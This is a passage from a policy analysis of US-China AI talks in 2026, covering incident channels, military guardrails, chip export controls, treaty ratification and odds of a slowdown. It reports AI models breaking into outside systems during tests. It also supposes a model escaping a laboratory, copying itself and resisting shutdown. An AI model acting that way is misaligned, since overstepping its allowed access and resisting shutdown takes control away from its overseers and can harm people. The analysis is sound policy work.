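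The Beijing meeting led to a Board of Trade, which negotiates tariff cuts, but the meeting seems to have achieved much less on AI. The two sides held their first AI talks under their trade consultations only in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes the leaders' remarks that month as the first time they had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

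The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, discussed AI with Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, and Xi began a state visit to Washington three days later. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026), China's summary of the visit, lists AI seventh of eight results. It announces a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents.

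Quotations in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show that the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), has almost the same wording as the Chinese text. But the fact sheet calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese text uses only "AI". The American name is misleading, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term.

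Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they thought it "good to have at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described a second understanding the next day: humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither understanding.

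| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Next round of the dialogue | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Both leaders favour them | No mention |
| Military use | Humans take part in every major decision | No mention |
| Human control in general | Bessent wants "human judgment firmly in command" | Xi wants AI always under human control |

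The military understanding would go further than the 2024 nuclear one because it would also cover conventional attacks. But only one side has described it in public, neither has defined "major action", and it includes no way to check compliance. It would arguably allow an officer to approve hundreds of AI-selected targets in an hour, because the officer would still be "involved".

### The incident channel and the missing date

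Suppose an American model escapes from a test and damages a Chinese power grid. With a working channel, Washington could explain what happened before Beijing concluded it was under attack. Officials would need to know whom to call, what to report and what to do next. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the governments' public statements settle none of this. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that without shared criteria a government could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

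*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported that negotiators had run short of time in September and left the specifics for November. It proposed that the two sides first define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that failed to report one. This last provision would be the first real obligation between the two governments on AI, because it attaches a consequence to not reporting.

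Bessent's agenda only partly overlapped with this. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that in a speech on 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and ways to keep humans in charge. The lists are compatible, and both would help a later treaty. Inspectors cannot enforce a rule about dangerous models until the parties agree on how to identify them.

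It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. Neither government had announced a date by the 17th, and a caption on Gilad Abiri's article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, published on the 24th, still described the next round as due that month. A delay of a few weeks would matter little in itself, but more if it came from a dispute over chips, as in Geneva.

Scher and colleagues sketch six stages leading to a halt and place an incident channel in the second. The two governments have part of that stage but lack the first stage's promise on cyberattacks and its tracking of chips. An incident channel also works after something has gone wrong, whereas a treaty would require notice before a dangerous training run began.

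### What Washington wants

On the day of his September talks with Xi, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is". Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as adding, "That is China's position also." Xi, however, told reporters and guests at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

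Trump was almost as firm in Shenzhen. He told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) group that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. According to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), he then said that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Agency's Turkish report (2026) describes him as opposing "globalist" regulation instead. The difference matters because he might accept a narrow treaty if he dislikes only strong rules, but would object to any treaty if he dislikes international ones.

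He spoke of "minimum guardrails" on the same day. In eight weeks he had moved from wanning no change to wanting some limit that he had not yet chosen. An official who favoured a treaty could build on that real change. But many guardrails would leave the race unrestricted. Requiring a human to approve a missile strike, for example, does not slow the training of any model. Bessent made this point when he said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using.

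The administration's conduct on chips fits that aim. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips that Chinese companies rent remotely in other countries' data centres. *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (Business Standard, 2026) also describes this route. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remains the best that China can buy under licence. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders were warm to each other in Shenzhen but left the dispute over chips unresolved.

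Export controls don't rule out a treaty. A government that knows who rents chips abroad has already built part of an inspection system and has something to offer in a negotiation. But for now, Washington is using the controls to stay ahead. Beijing can reasonably suspect that a treaty on American terms would also be meant to keep the United States ahead, as Moscow suspected of the Baruch Plan.

American companies have even more to protect. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The sum covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. A joint slowdown would let most of this investment earn money, because companies could keep serving customers and adding computing capacity. A halt would leave data centres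 running existing models but remove the main reason to build many of the new ones. Companies would therefore have much more reason to lobby against a halt than a slowdown.

### What Beijing wants

Xi has been more willing than Trump to talk about limits, and China's government has allowed much blunter warnings than Xi's own. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*.

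The Party controls Qiushi closely and uses it to tell officials what to think about, though an essay there isn't a decision. Kokotajlo assumed in July that Chinese leaders probably did not take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. The essay is some evidence that this is changing, or at least that someone senior wants it to change.

The planned legislation is stronger evidence that Beijing is concerned about AI, but weaker evidence that it wants a treaty. On 3 November China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng. Companies in China already have to register many public chatbots with the authorities. This register, and the state's power over companies, could let China put a treaty into effect faster than the United States could. But Beijing can write,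 enforce and relax a domestic law as it pleases. It has not offered in any of these public statements to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres, which Washington would need.

Xi does not want AI to stop either. At the APEC meeting he called AI and the digital economy "engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged other countries to adopt AI more widely. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through industry, health care and government. This focus on adoption supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's doubts, described in the section on deterrence, about whether the Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence. But some Chinese companies do want to build it. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal in September 2025.

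A government that mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals could give up superintelligence without losing much, and might welcome a rule that stopped an American company from building it first. It would find a strict limit on chips harder to accept, because the AI in its factories runs on the same chips.

China is also trying to make those chips itself. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200 while China built its own chips, and that the country was probably "many years behind". He was defending the export controls, so he had a motive for saying so, but Epoch AI's estimates also suggest that China is behind. One of China's largest AI data centres, which uses Huawei's chips, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest American one.

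Each year that China spends developing its own chip industry makes a treaty harder to verify. While China depends on foreign chips, Washington can count many of them as they leave the factory. Once Chinese factories supply Chinese data centres, inspectors would need access to both.

### Sign now or catch up first

A country that is behind in AI may prefer to wait until it can negotiate as an equal. Whether this is wise depends on what could happen before it catches up.

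Suppose a treaty signed today, which would leave China in second place, is worth 3 points to Beijing. An equal treaty signed after China has caught up is worth 5, and losing the race before then is worth −5. If r is the chance of losing, waiting is worth 5(1 − r) − 5r, or 5 − 10r, which is more than 3 as long as r is below 20 per cent. These figures are invented, but a government that believed its rival was months ahead and superintelligence many years away could easily put r lower than that.

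China has less reason to wait if the race could end in a catastrophe for everyone. Let c be the chance that this happens before China catches up, and score the catastrophe at −20 points. Waiting is then worth 5 − 10r − 25c. If c is 5 per cent, China should wait only if r is below 7.5 per cent. If c is above 8 per cent, China should sign now even if it would otherwise be certain to catch up.

The United States faces a similar choice, but with opposite incentives. If the American lead is growing, Washington will get better terms by waiting, and if it is shrinking, Beijing will. When the two governments care only about their relative position and agree on how it is changing, one of them always prefers to delay. Both can want to sign at the same time only if they fear something that delay makes worse for both, or if they disagree about whether China is catching up. This is why the Qiushi essay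 may matter more than the state of China's chip industry.

The United States could also offer China something in return for signing sooner. The obvious offer is access to chips, which Beijing has asked for since Geneva. China Daily complained in an editorial (November 2026) that Washington was calling for cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. Singer thinks the United States should refuse any deal that eases export controls in return for safety promises. He has a point, because it would be hard to check the promises or take back the chips. His objection is weaker for chips installed in data centres where inspectors could monitor their use, but no such data centres exist yet. Tariff cuts would be a safer offer, and the two governments are already negotiating cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each side.

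Singer also rejects a grand bargain, which he calls neither realistic nor desirable. He would start with an exchange of methods for testing extreme risks, without sharing the details of dangerous knowledge. The exchange would not limit anyone, but it might bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together. Disagreement about the danger was one of the main reasons restraint failed in the game-theory examples.

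### What an American president could promise

Even a US president who wanted a treaty would struggle to bind the country to it. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. New START passed with 71 votes in 2010. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty got 48 in 1999, and the United States has never ratified it.

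A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement or a purely political commitment, but the next president can drop either just as easily. Barack Obama's 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a political commitment, and Trump abandoned it three years later. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

Senate approval is hard to win, but it may not stop a later president from leaving a treaty. The Senate had approved both the ABM and INF treaties, and presidents later withdrew from them on their own authority. When members of Congress sued to stop Jimmy Carter from ending the defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court threw the case out in 1979. Beijing would therefore know that any American promise might last only until the next election. Kokotajlo thinks there is about an even chance that AI will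 have fully automated AI research by the time Trump's term ends in January 2029, so by his estimate the present administration may have to make the most important decisions.

Congress would probably have to pass ordinary laws too. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that a treaty doesn't automatically become law that American courts can enforce. Congress passed such a law for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998. It requires officials to get a warrant if a site's owner refuses an inspection, and it lets the president turn away inspectors who might threaten national security. The same presidential power in an AI law would let a president keep Chinese inspectors out of the data centres that worried Beijing most, and China would then demand an equal right to refuse inspectors.

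Private ownership could also make a treaty expensive, because the Fifth Amendment obliges the government to pay for private property that it takes. A cap on training would probably count as regulation, which usually requires no compensation, but forcing companies to surrender their chips might count as taking them. If a treaty made a tenth of the $3 trillion in commitments worthless, and courts ordered full compensation, the bill would be $300 billion. Lawsuits could delay the treaty for years while training continued.

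The halt draft's ban on research would face the strongest legal challenge. A federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech covers computer source code. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it gave up six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. Negotiators who wanted an agreement that could survive in American courts would do better to start with limits on chips and large training runs.

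Yuyuan Tantian quotes a Californian state senator, Jerry McNerney, who suggests that his state could move first and build trust with China while Washington hesitates. California can regulate the companies based there, including several of the most important in AI. But the Constitution forbids states to make treaties, and they need the consent of Congress for lesser agreements with foreign powers.

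Xi faces no comparable obstacles, so China could ratify a treaty quickly, but he could also abandon it with little domestic resistance.

### Whether an incident could change minds

In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health-statistics service during an internal test. Anthropic later disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration error connected the models to the internet. For several weeks before the September summit, prominent figures in technology and politics called for stricter rules.

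The order of events suggests, but doesn't prove, that these incidents helped to produce the incident channel. Bessent was already warning by May that AI could help attackers hit American banks on a large scale, and both governments had their earlier dialogue in Geneva to revive.

The incidents have not persuaded Trump to accept strong rules, which is not surprising, because no one was seriously hurt and a sceptic can blame careless testing. Evidence strengthens a belief only if it would be less likely were the belief false. In the game-theory section's first example, restraint became stable once a government put the risk of catastrophe at one in six. To reach that figure, a government that now puts the risk at 5 per cent would need evidence nearly four times as likely if AI is that dangerous as if it isn't. A model getting out of a badly configured test is much weaker evidence than that.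 A model that escaped from a well-guarded laboratory, copied itself and resisted attempts to shut it down might be enough.

Nuclear history suggests that after a fright, governments agree to communicate before they agree to limits. After the Cuban missile crisis ended in October 1962, Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline the following June and a partial ban on nuclear tests in August, but they did not open the NPT for signature until 1968. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents, but it set no limits on reactors. Communication comes first because no one has to give anything up. The United States and China have started communicating about AI without a disaster, which is encouraging, but agreeing to limits is much harder.

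A worse incident could also push them apart. If American agencies traced a devastating cyberattack to a Chinese model, many in Washington would conclude that the country needed better models of its own. Bessent already argues this about smaller attacks. If an American model accidentally damaged Chinese hospitals, Beijing might not believe it was an accident. The incident most likely to lead to a treaty would harm both countries, have a cause that scientists in both could confirm, and show that the developers had lost control despite trying hard to keep it. Supporters of a treaty can't count on such an incident, but they can have a draft and tested inspection equipment ready, since public alarm may fade before they could produce either.

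### The odds

*AI 2040* gives its own plan a 5 to 20 per cent chance of coming about. The estimate comes from people who know the plan well but want it to succeed, so it may be too high. In autumn 2026, Washington and Beijing made more progress on AI in three months than in the previous two years, but the United States also tightened its chip controls in the same week that its president called for guardrails.

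An agreement can be worth attempting even if it is unlikely to succeed. If a slowdown has about an even chance of lasting ten years, as one author thinks, the chance of a deal that both starts and lasts is between 2.5 and 10 per cent. A co-author estimates that carrying the plan out well would make a great future 75 percentage points more likely than having no slowdown. Multiplying these figures gives an expected gain of about 2 to 7.5 points, assuming there would be no deal unless someone tried to get one. Few other policies could plausibly improve humanity's prospects by that much.

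But a failed attempt could do harm, for example by persuading one side to slow down while the other carried on. On the same figures, with a 5 per cent chance of a deal, the attempt is worth making unless failure would lower the chance of a great future by more than about 2 percentage points. If a lasting slowdown would raise that chance by only 10 points, not 75, the limit would be about a quarter of a point. The case for trying therefore depends much more on how dangerous the race is than on whether the chance of a deal is 5 or 20 per cent.

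It also depends on what the two countries attempt. An incident channel, shared tests and registers of chips would be useful even if no treaty followed, and neither country would fall behind in AI by adopting them. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could name the people who will respond on the incident channel and define an incident that both must report. If they can't agree on that, the lower end of the authors' range looks more realistic than the upper end.
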